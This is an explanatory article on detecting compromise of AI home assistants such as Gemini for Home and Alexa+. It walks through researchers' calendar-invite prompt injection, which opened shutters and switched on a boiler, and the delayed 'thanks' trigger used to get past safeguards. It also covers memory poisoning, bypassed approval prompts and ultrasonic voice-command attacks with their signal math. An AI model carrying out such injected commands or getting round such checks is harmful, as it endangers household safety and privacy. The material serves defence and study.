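# How to tell whether an AI assistant that controls home devices has been compromised

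## How a home assistant acts, and what it means for one to be compromised

An AI home assistant is software that takes spoken or typed requests and controls devices in a house, such as lamps, thermostats, blinds, locks, boilers, and motorized windows. Google offers Gemini for Home, and Amazon offers Alexa+. People who want to build their own often start from Home Assistant, an open-source program for running a smart home.

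Earlier voice assistants matched fairly rigid phrases to actions. According to Mint's *Amazon Alexa+ review*, every request to the old Alexa needed careful wording and often a repeat of the wake word, the word that makes the speaker start listening. Current products use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to interpret loosely worded requests and choose actions. This makes them much easier to talk to, but it also means that the program choosing whether to open a window reads text from many sources, some of them outside the household.

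An assistant is compromised when someone decides, without the household's permission, what it does or what it tells the user. Such a person could get in at several points, which are easiest to find by following one request from start to finish.

### The path of one request

Somebody in the bedroom says "open the bedroom window".

A speaker starts recording when it picks up the wake word. Anyone within earshot can interfere at this point, and so can any device with a loudspeaker, such as a television or a phone on speaker. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* says that once a household switches to Gemini for Home, everyone in the home can use it immediately. An optional setting called Continued Conversation keeps the microphone listening for a few seconds after each answer, so the next request needs no wake word. Anyone with an unlocked phone or a login can also reach the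 assistant through the phone app.

Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. It can make mistakes without any attack, and someone who knows how it fails can craft sounds to exploit those failures. In June 2026 Google announced that Gemini had become "more resilient at ignoring background speech", so presumably it had been treating some background speech as requests.

Next the text reaches the language model. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how this worked in the Gemini assistants of early 2025. One model acted as an orchestrator, which planned a series of tasks for the request and carried them out through subordinate agents (one for the calendar, one for Google Home and so on). Each agent had its own tools, which are functions that do something in the world or fetch information. The model's context, meaning all the text it uses to decide, could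 include the conversation so far, facts the user had saved, and material from the user's emails, files and meetings. Anyone who can get text into the context can try to influence the decision, and for email that means anyone who has the address. The companies that supply the model have a different kind of influence. Alexa+, for example, combines Amazon's own Nova models with models from Anthropic, according to PPC Land's *amazon makes its ai assistant free for prime members in subscription gambit*.

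A model operates a device indirectly, by writing a structured line that names a tool and its arguments, such as "open, device: bedroom window". Ordinary software around the model reads this line, known as a tool call, and runs the function. The tool call is a natural place for a check because the software can refuse, demand a PIN or ask a question before anything moves. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026), since an update in November 2026 Gemini is more likely to ask "Which bedroom?" when several devices match, where it used to guess. The people who can interfere with a tool call are those who write the tools and those whose servers respond to it. Alexa+ can call outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to tools. According to Amazon's developer documentation, the outside server returns its response and Alexa+ does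 the language understanding, so text from another company's server becomes input to the assistant.

The command then travels to the window through a hub in the house or through the vendor's cloud, and often through the device maker's cloud too. The lock maker Nuki, for example, has customers link their Nuki Web account to Google Home. Someone with the login to either account may not need the language model, since an app can send the same command directly. Staff or intruders at either company could also interfere with the command, and if the house has a local hub, someone on the home network could too.

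A small computer at the window receives the command, runs the motor and reports the new position. Anyone who can replace its firmware (the software built into a device) can change both the movement and the report. Amazon's *What's New in Alexa-Enabled Smart Home* records that since March 2026 devices that use Matter, an industry standard for connecting home products, can receive firmware updates directly from Alexa. The company that runs the assistant can therefore also deliver changes to the software on those devices.

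The assistant's last step is to speak a reply, such as "The bedroom window is open." The model writes this sentence from what the tool returned and has no other information about the window. According to Amazon's guidance to developers, accurate device state depends on the device makers' software reporting changes promptly. The reply can therefore be false because the window's software sent the wrong position or because someone manipulated the model. A true reply may also go unheard because nobody is in the room.

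### What the current products can control

Gemini for Home was still in early access in late 2026, and Google's *gemini for home voice assistant* says it was available in dozens of languages and countries. It controls lights, blinds, thermostats, humidifiers and vacuum cleaners. Since May 2026 it has accepted a wider range of combined commands, so one sentence can lower the blinds, dim the lights and start a podcast. The same month, Google let camera events described in plain language trigger automations, such as "Red BMW enters driveway" or "Car door left open". These automations run without anyone speaking, based on the model's interpretation of a camera image.

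It is hard to tell from published information whether a home assistant can operate a lock. Google says on its help page for the Gemini phone app that Gemini can't do some things with security devices, "like unlocking a door for you", and that the app passes the user to the Google Home app for these. On the same page, Google warns that home controls are "for convenience only, not safety- or security-critical purposes". Nuki notes on its page that voice commands currently can't lock or unlock its doors through Google Home, because of the switch to Gemini and a limitation around PINs, but the same page still lists "Ok Google, lock the front door" as a sample command. In *From easier entry to smarter savings, here’s what’s new in Google Home*, Alexander (2026) announced keyless entry in November, a digital house key in Google Wallet that opens compatible locks from an Android phone and is in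 public preview. A household will learn more about whether its assistant can open the front door by trying it than by reading about it.

Alexa+ is expanding faster, at least in what Amazon has announced. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (July 23, 2026) introduced a toolkit that lets device makers give Alexa control of features it didn't previously support. The customer says what they want, and Alexa chooses the device and function. In Amazon's example, a football shirt needs a deep clean in cold water, and Alexa+ picks one of a washing machine's 30 cycles. The first brands include Bosch, Whirlpool, Eufy, Tapo and the lock maker Yale Home. In the same announcement, Amazon adopted MCP for outside services, with Priceline, Lyft and others due to start building later in the year. Both routes were in preview at that point, so not every Alexa+ home can be assumed to have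 them. The new Echo Dot also contains a hub for lights, locks and thermostats, according to Business Standard's *Amazon unveils five new Alexa-powered Echo devices for home*.

What a language model can do through Home Assistant depends on who set it up. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, explain that the standard interface for language models offers only "intents", a fixed vocabulary of household actions, and only on devices the owner has exposed to it. It excludes administrative tasks. They found this too narrow for their experiments and gave their models the general programming interface, which also manages integrations and automations. A hobbyist can do the same. The model can run at a cloud provider, which requires only an account and a key, or on a machine at home, although Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez ran out of memory when they tried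 to host their larger open models themselves.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means placing text, sound or images where a model will process them, so that it follows them as instructions. Nassi and colleagues distinguish a direct form, in which the user is the attacker, from an indirect form, in which the user is the victim and the instructions arrive inside something the assistant reads on the user's behalf. The indirect form is the one that matters in a home. The researchers put instructions in a calendar invitation and got Gemini to open windows and switch on a boiler in their own apartment. Google deployed several defences after they reported it.

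A model can obey instructions in a calendar entry because it receives them in the same sequence of text as the vendor's standing instructions, the list of devices and the user's request. Developers mark these parts off from one another and train the model to give the user's words more weight than the calendar's. But the marks are part of the sequence too, and the model's tendency to respect them is learned in training and holds only most of the time. Database software separates commands from data more reliably. A programmer can submit a query and a customer's name through separate slots, and the database will never run the name as a command. Nobody has an equivalent slot for a language model that must also understand what it reads.

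That last condition is the difficult one. An assistant that summarises an email has to take in the email's meaning, including any requests in it, and some of those requests are legitimate. A calendar entry that says "Open the bedroom window on Thursday morning" could be a note the user wrote to herself, or it could come from an invitation sent by a stranger. The wording is the same in both cases, so the model can distinguish them only if other software records who wrote the entry and passes that information along.

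Norm Hardy's article *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named a closely related problem. It describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a company's shared computer. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the file that held the company's billing records, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

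Nobody broke into the compiler, and its code ran as written. The operators and the user had each given it authority, and it had no way to mark whose authority it was using when it opened a particular file. A home assistant is in a similar position. The household has authorized it to control the windows, but it also handles text from people without that authority, so a stranger who can't open a window can try to get the assistant to open it.

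Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a thing and carries permission to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no token to give the compiler. This remedy only partly works for assistants. Hardy's compiler correctly treated a file name as a file name but applied the wrong permission, whereas a language model can treat a stranger's text as a command. Tight permissions don't prevent that, but they do limit the damage. If the part of the system that reads invitations has no access to the windows, an invitation can't make it open one. Such restrictions make the assistant less convenient, since much of the appeal of these products is that a single assistant reads the calendar and runs the house. The intents in Home Assistant are a restriction of this kind, but Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez set them aside to give their models more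 autonomy.

### Four questions inside "is it genuine?"

When somebody asks whether their assistant is genuine, they could be asking any of four things.

- Is this the real service and the real device?
- Is its software unaltered?
- Did the household give the instruction?
- Is the report to the user true?

The answers can easily differ within a single case. In Hardy's story the program was authentic and unmodified, and the harm came from an instruction its owners would never have given. An assistant can also report truthfully after obeying a forged command, as when a burglar shouts through the letterbox and the assistant opens a window, then announces that it is open. False reports also occur without a wrongdoer. In its May 2026 release notes, Google mentions fewer cases in which Gemini mistakenly claims that it can't perform a task it does support.

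These questions make it fairly easy to define the main kinds of compromise. In a hijack, the service, the account and the devices are authentic and the software is as the vendor shipped it, but the assistant follows a third party's instructions, usually because of prompt injection. The household may have asked for something, such as the day's appointments, but it didn't ask the assistant to operate the window. In a takeover, the third party has control through the account, access to the vendor's cloud, or the device itself. In an impersonation, a third party passes as the user, for example with a recorded or synthetic voice, or as the assistant, for example with a fake app or a voice that the user takes for Alexa.

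| Kind of compromise | Real service and device? | Software unaltered? | Household gave the instruction? | Report to the user true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps not |
| Takeover of the account | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| Takeover through the vendor's cloud | Yes | Perhaps not | No | Perhaps not |
| Takeover of the device | Yes, as hardware | Usually not | No | Perhaps not |
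| Impersonation of the user | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| Impersonation of the assistant | No | Does not apply | The real assistant may never receive it | No |

A hijack and an account takeover look nearly the same in the table, but they need different remedies because the third party gets in differently. A new password can shut out somebody with a stolen login, but it does nothing about a hijacker's invitation that is still in the calendar. In the bottom row, the real assistant is technically untouched, and the user is talking to something else. This hardly matters to the household, because a third party still decides what the voice tells them.

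The column about the household's instruction fails most often, and proof about the product can't settle it. A manufacturer can show that a speaker is authentic and runs the current software, but a speaker with a hijacked assistant would pass both tests.

The harm from a compromise depends on the device. Nassi and colleagues rate the effect on safety as moderate for switching on a boiler or turning off the lights, and as severe for opening a window, because a burglar could come in through it.

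### Hard cases

If somebody asks for the bedroom window to be closed and the assistant mishears, it may lower the bedroom blinds or open the window in the other bedroom. This isn't a compromise, because no third party is involved. It would be one if somebody had designed a sound to make the recogniser mishear. Anyone trying to detect a compromise still has to consider innocent errors, because they are the usual cause of unexplained actions. HomeBench, a set of 175,000 smart-home test cases, gives some idea of how common errors are. One category mixes valid and invalid orders for several devices at once, and Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez report that the best model in the original tests succeeded on 38% of those cases. This is the hardest category, and current models are surely better than the ones tested, but a household that treated every odd action as an attack would still be wrong nearly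 every time.

A television that sets off the assistant is harder to classify. If a character in a drama happens to say the wake word and then something like a command, nobody is directing the assistant, and the event counts as a mishearing. But if an advertiser writes the line so that speakers in people's homes will respond, the advertiser is directing them without permission, and the assistant counts as compromised for as long as it responds. The closest fit is impersonation of the user, because the assistant treats the advertiser's voice as if it came from someone in the room. The definition depends on intent, which a recording may not reveal because the sound could be exactly the same in both cases. A household can still establish that the command came from the television, which is enough for most purposes.

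A vendor's update doesn't compromise an assistant, even if the household didn't want it. Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*, reports that Google will retire the old Assistant on home devices on August 2, 2027. Households that haven't moved to Gemini for Home by then won't be able to use their speakers and displays, according to Fakti's *Google to discontinue its apps for home devices*, and Google's help page says that a home that has switched can't switch back. ChannelNews' *Google’s Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* (2026) describes complaints that tasks that worked reliably under Assistant have become inconsistent. But the household accepted a product whose vendor maintains the software, so "unaltered" has to mean unaltered by anyone except the vendor acting in that role. Otherwise, every security patch would count as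 an attack. If an intruder pushed a malicious update through the same channel, that would be a takeover.

This reasoning has a gap, though, because permission to maintain software isn't permission to change it in any way. A vendor that quietly changed an assistant to work against the people in the home, say by recording them for a purpose they had never agreed to, would exceed what the household allowed and could fairly count as a third party. The definition of compromise doesn't settle where the vendor's permission ends, which is partly a question for contract and consumer law.

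Technical evidence is most misleading when a former partner still has a login. The service is real, the software is unaltered, and the password is correct and may have been shared willingly by the household. As far as the system can tell, an authorised user turned up the heating. But the permission ended with the relationship, even if nobody changed the settings, so the former partner is now a third party with access to the account. This is a takeover, even though it involved no hacking. The access can also grow. According to Google's help page, when somebody connects Google Home to the Gemini phone app, the app can control the same homes as the signed-in account, including "any homes and devices that are added later". A former partner whose membership was never removed may therefore be able to control a lock bought after the separation.

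Defining "compromised" as control without the household's permission works only when people agree on who belongs to the household and what they have permitted. Two people who are divorcing may disagree, even though both own the house and pay for the heating. A person may also use the assistant to frighten or control someone they still live with. This is abuse, but the definitions don't count it as a compromise because the abuser belongs to the household.

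## Instructions hidden in messages and calendars

In early 2025, Nassi and colleagues tested how much harm an attacker could do to an assistant's user with little more than that user's email address. They attacked three assistants that run on Google's Gemini: the web app, the phone app and the Gemini version of Google Assistant. They reported the results to Google on February 22, 2025, and presented them at the Black Hat security conference that August. They used only their own accounts and devices, so the results show what the software would do but not how an unsuspecting household would react.

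### From an invitation to an open window

An attacker needs to do little more than send a meeting invitation with instructions for the assistant in its title. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded, so a strict setting may keep the invitation out. In Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, contends that Nassi and colleagues had changed the default setting. They replied that some of their attacks worked through an email subject or a document title instead. The setting probably matters less for a home than this dispute suggests, because someone who wants to open a particular window may already be in the user's contacts. The researchers give the example of a former friend who plans to steal from the apartment.

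The invitation does nothing when it arrives. Later, the user asks Gemini what is coming up that week. The orchestrator (the model that plans how to handle each request) sends the question to the calendar agent, which fetches the events and returns their titles, including the planted one. That title contains an instruction to wait until the user makes an ordinary reply, such as "thanks", and then have the Google Home agent open the window. Gemini lists the week's events, and when the user says "thanks", the agent opens the window.

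Google had already built two barriers against this kind of attack. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the calendar agent could not call the Google Home agent directly. Each agent also kept its context private and passed on only its output. But the calendar agent's output was a list of events that included the planted title, so the stranger's text entered the context of the orchestrator, the one model with permission to start every agent. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on such systems, calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse", in which the system stops separating the directives that control it from the content it is supposed to process.

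The delay until the user said "thanks" was meant to get around Google's existing safeguards, according to Wired. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had shown the same technique against Gemini in February 2024 and again a year later. It probably works because safeguards apply most strictly to what an assistant does immediately after reading outside material, and by the time the user says "thanks", the newest text in the context is the user's own.

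The delay also makes the attack hard to connect with its cause. The user asked a question and got an answer, and the window moved only after the conversation seemed to be over. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to act, but only in a way that people do several times a day. Two pieces of evidence would still distinguish the session from a normal one. The calendar contains an event with a very strange title, visible to anyone who opens the calendar. The assistant also made a call to Google Home that matches no request from the user, but only someone with a record of the calls can see it.

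The demonstration may have opened shutters rather than windows. Wired describes smart shutters rolling up over four windows in the living room and kitchen of a Tel Aviv apartment, while the lights went out and the boiler came on. A raised shutter lets people look in, but a burglar would still have to get past the glass. None of the researchers' scenarios involved a lock, although they list locks among the devices the Google Home agent could control.

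### The fourteen scenarios

Nassi and colleagues sort their scenarios into five classes, according to how far the planted text gets.

Short-term context poisoning changes what the assistant tells the user during one session. When one of the researchers asked about his meetings, Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse. In another test, Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and supplied a link. Long-term memory poisoning lasts beyond the session. In tool misuse, the agent that fetched the hidden text then uses another of its own tools, as when the calendar agent deleted an event.

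Automatic agent invocation is the class that matters most in a home, because text read by one agent causes a different agent to act. A calendar entry could therefore affect the windows, the boiler and the lights. Automatic app invocation, which worked only on Android, starts other apps on the user's phone. The researchers got Gemini to join a Zoom call with the camera on, and to open a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location. They also had Gemini send the titles of six meetings to an outside server by writing them into a web address.

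| Class | Scenario | Risk without the proposed defences | Risk with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive or frightening speech | High | Low |
| | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening the windows | Critical | Medium |
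| | Switching on the boiler | High | Low |
| | Switching the lights | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file to the phone | Medium | Very low |
| | Locating the user | High | Low |
| | Streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| | Stealing details of meetings | Very high | Medium |
| | Stealing emails | Critical | Medium |
| | A worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |

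The evidence is stronger for some of the fourteen than for others. For disinformation, the researchers rely on Rehberger's earlier work, and they infer from the spam test that phishing would also work. They describe the worm as something somebody could build by combining email theft with automatic sending. They did carry out the three home scenarios.

### How the risk ratings work

The ratings come from a method that Nassi and colleagues adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. Each scenario gets one score for impact and another for likelihood, and a grid combines the two.

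The impact rating is the most severe of four ratings (financial, operational, safety and privacy). For the windows, the most severe is privacy, rated "critical" because somebody could photograph people in their home without their consent. That reasoning fits the shutters in Tel Aviv fairly well. For the boiler and the lights, the most severe is safety, rated "moderate".

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack:

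| Factor | Without the proposed defences | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of GPUs, the chips that run AI models) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (a specialist with doctoral-level skills in AI) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (the inner workings of the defences) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
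| User interaction | 2 (a frequent request) | 2 (a frequent request) |
| Average | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 | 7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and one from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely". On the grid, a critical impact gives a critical risk if it is very likely and a medium risk if it is unlikely, so the risk for the windows drops from critical to medium. The boiler and the lights have a moderate impact, so their risk drops from high to low.

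The researchers estimated the second column of scores from what an attacker would need, without building the full set of defences and trying to break it. The result is fragile because the average of 1.17 is just below the cutoff of 1.2. One more point on any factor would bring the total to 8 and the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely", which would put the windows back at high and the boiler at medium. Cutting the preparation from several months to under a month would be enough to cause this change.

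OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in other models, including prompt injections, so that the company can fix them before release. If a model can automate this work, it is no longer safe to assume that an attacker must be a specialist with months to spare.

Nassi and colleagues' headline figure, that 73% of the threats carry a high to critical risk, is slightly too high. They rate four threats critical, two very high and four high, which makes 10 of 14, or 71%. They may have counted video streaming twice, since their table lists it once for calendar invitations and once for email, and 11 of 15 is 73%.

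### When the assistant remembers the attack

Gemini can store facts about the user under "Saved Info" and use them in later conversations. A planted instruction normally has no effect after the session ends, unless it gets the assistant to write something to Saved Info. The assistant will then treat the stored item as something the user wanted it to remember, even after the user deletes the calendar invitation that contained the instruction and starts a new conversation. Rehberger demonstrated this against the Gemini web app in February 2025.

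Nassi and colleagues rated the risk as low, which looks like an underestimate. They considered only disinformation, such as an assistant that keeps promoting a particular investment. A stored item that changes how the assistant runs the house would have a different impact, and their table does not include it.

Later work by one of the three authors, Or Yair of the security firm SafeBreach, makes the omission more important. He found that Gemini on Android could take instructions from messaging apps' notifications. He reported this on August 17, 2025, and Google has since fixed the vulnerability, according to Rambler's *Gemini на Android можно было обмануть через обычное уведомление*. Yair's demonstrations included controlling smart-home devices, bypassing Gemini's requests for approval, and poisoning its long-term memory. Rambler reports that Gemini could store a false fact about the user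 at the account level, so the fact would presumably follow the user across devices. According to Mondo's *Noćna mora na Androidu*, the planted commands could remain active days later, even in new chats.

A poisoned memory is harder to recognise than a poisoned calendar. An event title full of orders to an AI looks wrong to anyone who reads it, but a false line in a list of preferences, such as "likes the bedroom window open at night", looks like all the others. Only the person it describes can tell that it is false, and in a shared home someone else may be checking the list.

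As a remedy, Nassi and colleagues propose barring the assistant from writing to Saved Info after it has used a tool that brings in outside data. This would make the assistant somewhat less convenient. For example, a user would have to dictate the date of a school concert instead of asking the assistant to save it from an email.

### Classifiers, reminders and training

Google asked for 90 days to respond to the study, and its reply appears in the paper. The company called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them. It also said that it had sped up work on several defences and deployed them before the disclosure. Some of these ask the user to approve an action, and others are meant to stop the attack before approval is needed.

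Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains how the automatic layers work. Classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models, scan emails and files for malicious instructions. Depending on what they find, the system blocks the whole response, removes the unsafe part or lets everything through. Another layer surrounds outside content with reminders for the model to stick to the user's task and ignore orders in that content. Microsoft marks off untrusted text with a related technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Google also removes suspicious links, which helps against data theft but doesn't stop a hidden instruction from opening a window. Nassi and colleagues say Google's defenses as a whole were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests.

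Google also trains the model itself to resist hidden instructions. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses, and Google uses the successful attacks to train it. These tests have to adapt to the defences, because real attackers do. SecurityWeek reported that when attacks could adapt to Gemini 2.0's defences, their success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases.

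It is hard to say how much protection these defences give. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure doesn't measure protection against prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that Google runs simulated attacks with and without each defence. This is the right experiment, but he doesn't give the results. His only figure is a 75% increase in the production of synthetic attack data. He names Gmail and Docs as apps in the simulations but doesn't mention Google Home. To his credit, he says the problem can't be solved once and then left alone.

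Google also did not publish how often its defense raises false alarms, which would be the main drawback here. A classifier that removes anything resembling a command will also remove legitimate text, such as the user's own note to open the window on Thursday.

### Isolation, limits on chains and comparison runs

Other defences restrict what the assistant can do, however convincing the text is. Nassi and colleagues recommend strict isolation between agents, in which each agent shares only its output with the orchestrator. Gemini already worked that way when they attacked it, and an agent's output carried the instruction. Isolation is worth having because it stops one agent from reading another's private context, but it would not have stopped the attack from opening the window.

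They also recommend limiting chains of tools. One version allows only one agent each time the model runs. The delayed attack gets past that, because the calendar agent runs when the user asks about the week and the Google Home agent runs alone later, when the user says "thanks". A stricter version bars the assistant from starting other agents once it has used a tool that brings in outside data. This would work if the ban continued into the next turn, but it would also block the kind of request people buy these products for, such as "check when I get home on Friday and have the heating on by then".

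Google has adopted rules of this kind. Gavish describes a central policy engine that governs which tool calls Gemini may make and how it may chain them. Because these rules are settings in ordinary software, Google can change them faster than it can retrain a model. Gavish doesn't say whether they cover the sequence from Calendar to Google Home.

A more original idea is to compare two runs of the same session. The system works out what it would do with the outside data in the context, simulates the session without that data, and checks with the user if the outcomes differ. In the window attack, "thanks" would lead to a call to Google Home with the invitation present and to "you're welcome" without it. The system has to compare actions, since the wording of an answer about the calendar will change when the calendar is missing. It also has to keep comparing for as long as the outside text remains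 in the context. Each comparison needs at least one extra run of the model, which adds expense and delay, and legitimate requests that depend on the calendar will also trigger questions. Nassi and colleagues did not measure how well the method protects users or how much expense and delay it adds.

### Keeping outside text away from the decision

The most thorough designs prevent outside text from determining which actions the assistant takes, even if that text misleads a model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the best-known example, CaMeL, which uses two models. The first turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any emails or calendar events. The second reads that outside material and extracts the data the program needs, but it has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and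 checks every tool call against a set of rules.

Suppose the user asks about the week's events. The program fetches the events and summarises them, and none of its steps involves a window. The planted title can't add one, because the model that writes programs never reads the title. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, since permission depends on where a request came from rather than on which program handles it.

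CaMeL makes an assistant less flexible. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for such assistants, with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%. Seven points is a modest loss for a guarantee, though it will tend to fall on tasks where the next step depends on what a message says, such as when someone tells the assistant to "do what the plumber's email asks."

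Microsoft's FIDES has a similar aim. According to PYMNTS, it uses information flow control to prevent indirect injection through fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. Information flow control software labels data and applies the same labels to everything derived from it. In a home, a rule could block any command to a window if text from a stranger influenced the decision.

Neither design ensures that the assistant's answers are accurate. The model that reads the calendar can still produce a false summary, which the user will hear. The assistant could therefore be compromised even if the windows are safe. Xu and colleagues found that research on defending the model itself is well established, while research on the risks between cooperating agents, such as those in Gemini, remains exploratory.

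### What developers measured in 2026

Developers describe how they tested a new model in a document called a system card. The 2026 cards contain far better numbers on prompt injection than anything from the time of the invitation study, though the developers test different things.

How often hidden instructions succeed depends heavily on where the model is working and how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports that, according to the February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

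Newer models resist these attacks much better. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded about 31% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* says that the July 2026 card for Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, though that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of around 2%.

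In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rate within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which did almost the same as its predecessor.

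OpenAI's own figures are hard to compare with these. Its card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gives a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, down from 0.998 for an earlier model, and VentureBeat points out that the card contains nothing else on the subject. In October, OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness against indirect injection for GPT-6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The tests differ, so this score can't be converted to a failure rate of about 3% and used to show that the model had nearly caught up with Opus 5. OpenAI also says that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a high score on one of them is now weak evidence of robustness.

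Gray Swan has since begun to publish its own comparisons, which is better than relying on developers to test their own models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Open-weight models like Nemotron, which anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable. This is a problem for Home Assistant users who run a model at home to protect their privacy, because they may be choosing from the more vulnerable group and they don't get the classifiers that a large vendor puts around its own model.

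These rates are for models. Gemini for Home and Alexa+ add their own permissions and filters, and neither Google nor Amazon seems to have published a rate for the finished product. A rate of 2 percent within 15 attempts is reassuring for any one household but less so across millions of homes, because, as Nassi and colleagues note, attacking another person takes only another email. Within one household, 15 peculiar calendar invitations would also be hard to overlook. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

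### Whether this has happened in a real home

The known attacks of this kind are demonstrations by researchers, and no public report seems to describe one on a household that hadn't agreed to take part. Wen told Wired that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws described in the invitation study, and that real-world prompt-injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". Mondo reports no evidence that anyone had used Yair's later discovery.

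Google can search its own systems for planted instructions, so Wen's statement is better evidence than an outsider's impression. But the company has an interest in the answer, and he was speaking in August 2025 about those particular flaws. The lack of reports from victims is weaker evidence, since a family that comes home to find the boiler on is unlikely to suspect that a calendar entry caused it. Nassi and colleagues estimate that people who are away could take hours or days to notice that the boiler or the lights had come on.

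Attackers also have little reason to target most homes. An open window is useful only to someone who can get to it, unlike stolen emails, which a criminal can use from anywhere. The most likely attacker is therefore someone nearby who has chosen a particular home, quite possibly someone whose invitations the calendar already accepts.

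## Whether a command came from someone in the household

An attacker who lives nearby may not need to send an invitation, because they can try to command the assistant by sound. They could impersonate the user by shouting through the letterbox, playing a recording, or sending a signal that the microphone picks up but people can't hear.

### What a wake word checks

A speaker detects its wake word by checking whether a sound resembles "Alexa" or "Hey Google", regardless of who or what made it. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) explains that the Amazon Echo accepted "Alexa" from anybody who said it loudly and clearly, while Apple's Siri responded only to the person who had trained it. A phone usually has one owner, whereas a kitchen speaker has to work for the whole family and their guests.

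*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) points out that these products treat anyone close enough to give a command as legitimate, and rely on walls, locked doors and closed windows to keep everyone else out. This is tolerable when a speaker controls a lamp, but circular when it can unlock the front door, because the locked door is supposed to keep strangers away from the speaker. In the paper's tests, Google Home and Alexa speakers refused purchases from voices they didn't recognise but let the same voices unlock doors, presumably because a purchase needs an account to bill.

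### Ultrasound, lasers and a speaker that obeys itself

People can't hear sound above about 20 kHz, but many microphones respond to it. Zhang and colleagues took a recorded command, m(t), and used it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f. Their loudspeaker emitted

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft)

A microphone's output isn't perfectly proportional to the sound that reaches it. It also contains a small part proportional to the square of that sound. Since cos²(2πft) equals ½ + ½cos(4πft), the squared part contains

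½(1 + m(t))² = ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)²

along with more ultrasound. The electronics then filter out the ultrasound, but by that point the microphone has already produced m(t), which is ordinary speech. The last term adds some distortion.

The attack worked on nearly all of the 16 devices in the study, with a maximum range of 2 to 175 cm depending on the device. In a fairly quiet laboratory, the command "open the back door" worked on an Echo from 165 cm away. Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports success on an Echo from more than two metres. Noise made the attack much less reliable. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time against office noise, 80% of the time against café noise and 30% against street noise. A portable version, made from a phone and less than $3 of extra parts, reached only 27 cm. Even a later array of 61 loudspeakers reached only 7.6 metres,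 according to Sugawara and colleagues, so the attacker more or less has to be in the room or leave a device there.

One phone, the iPhone 6 Plus, resisted inaudible commands well, which suggests that better microphones could largely solve the problem. But neither Amazon nor Google seems to have announced such a change, and *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) still describes the attack as hard to stop.

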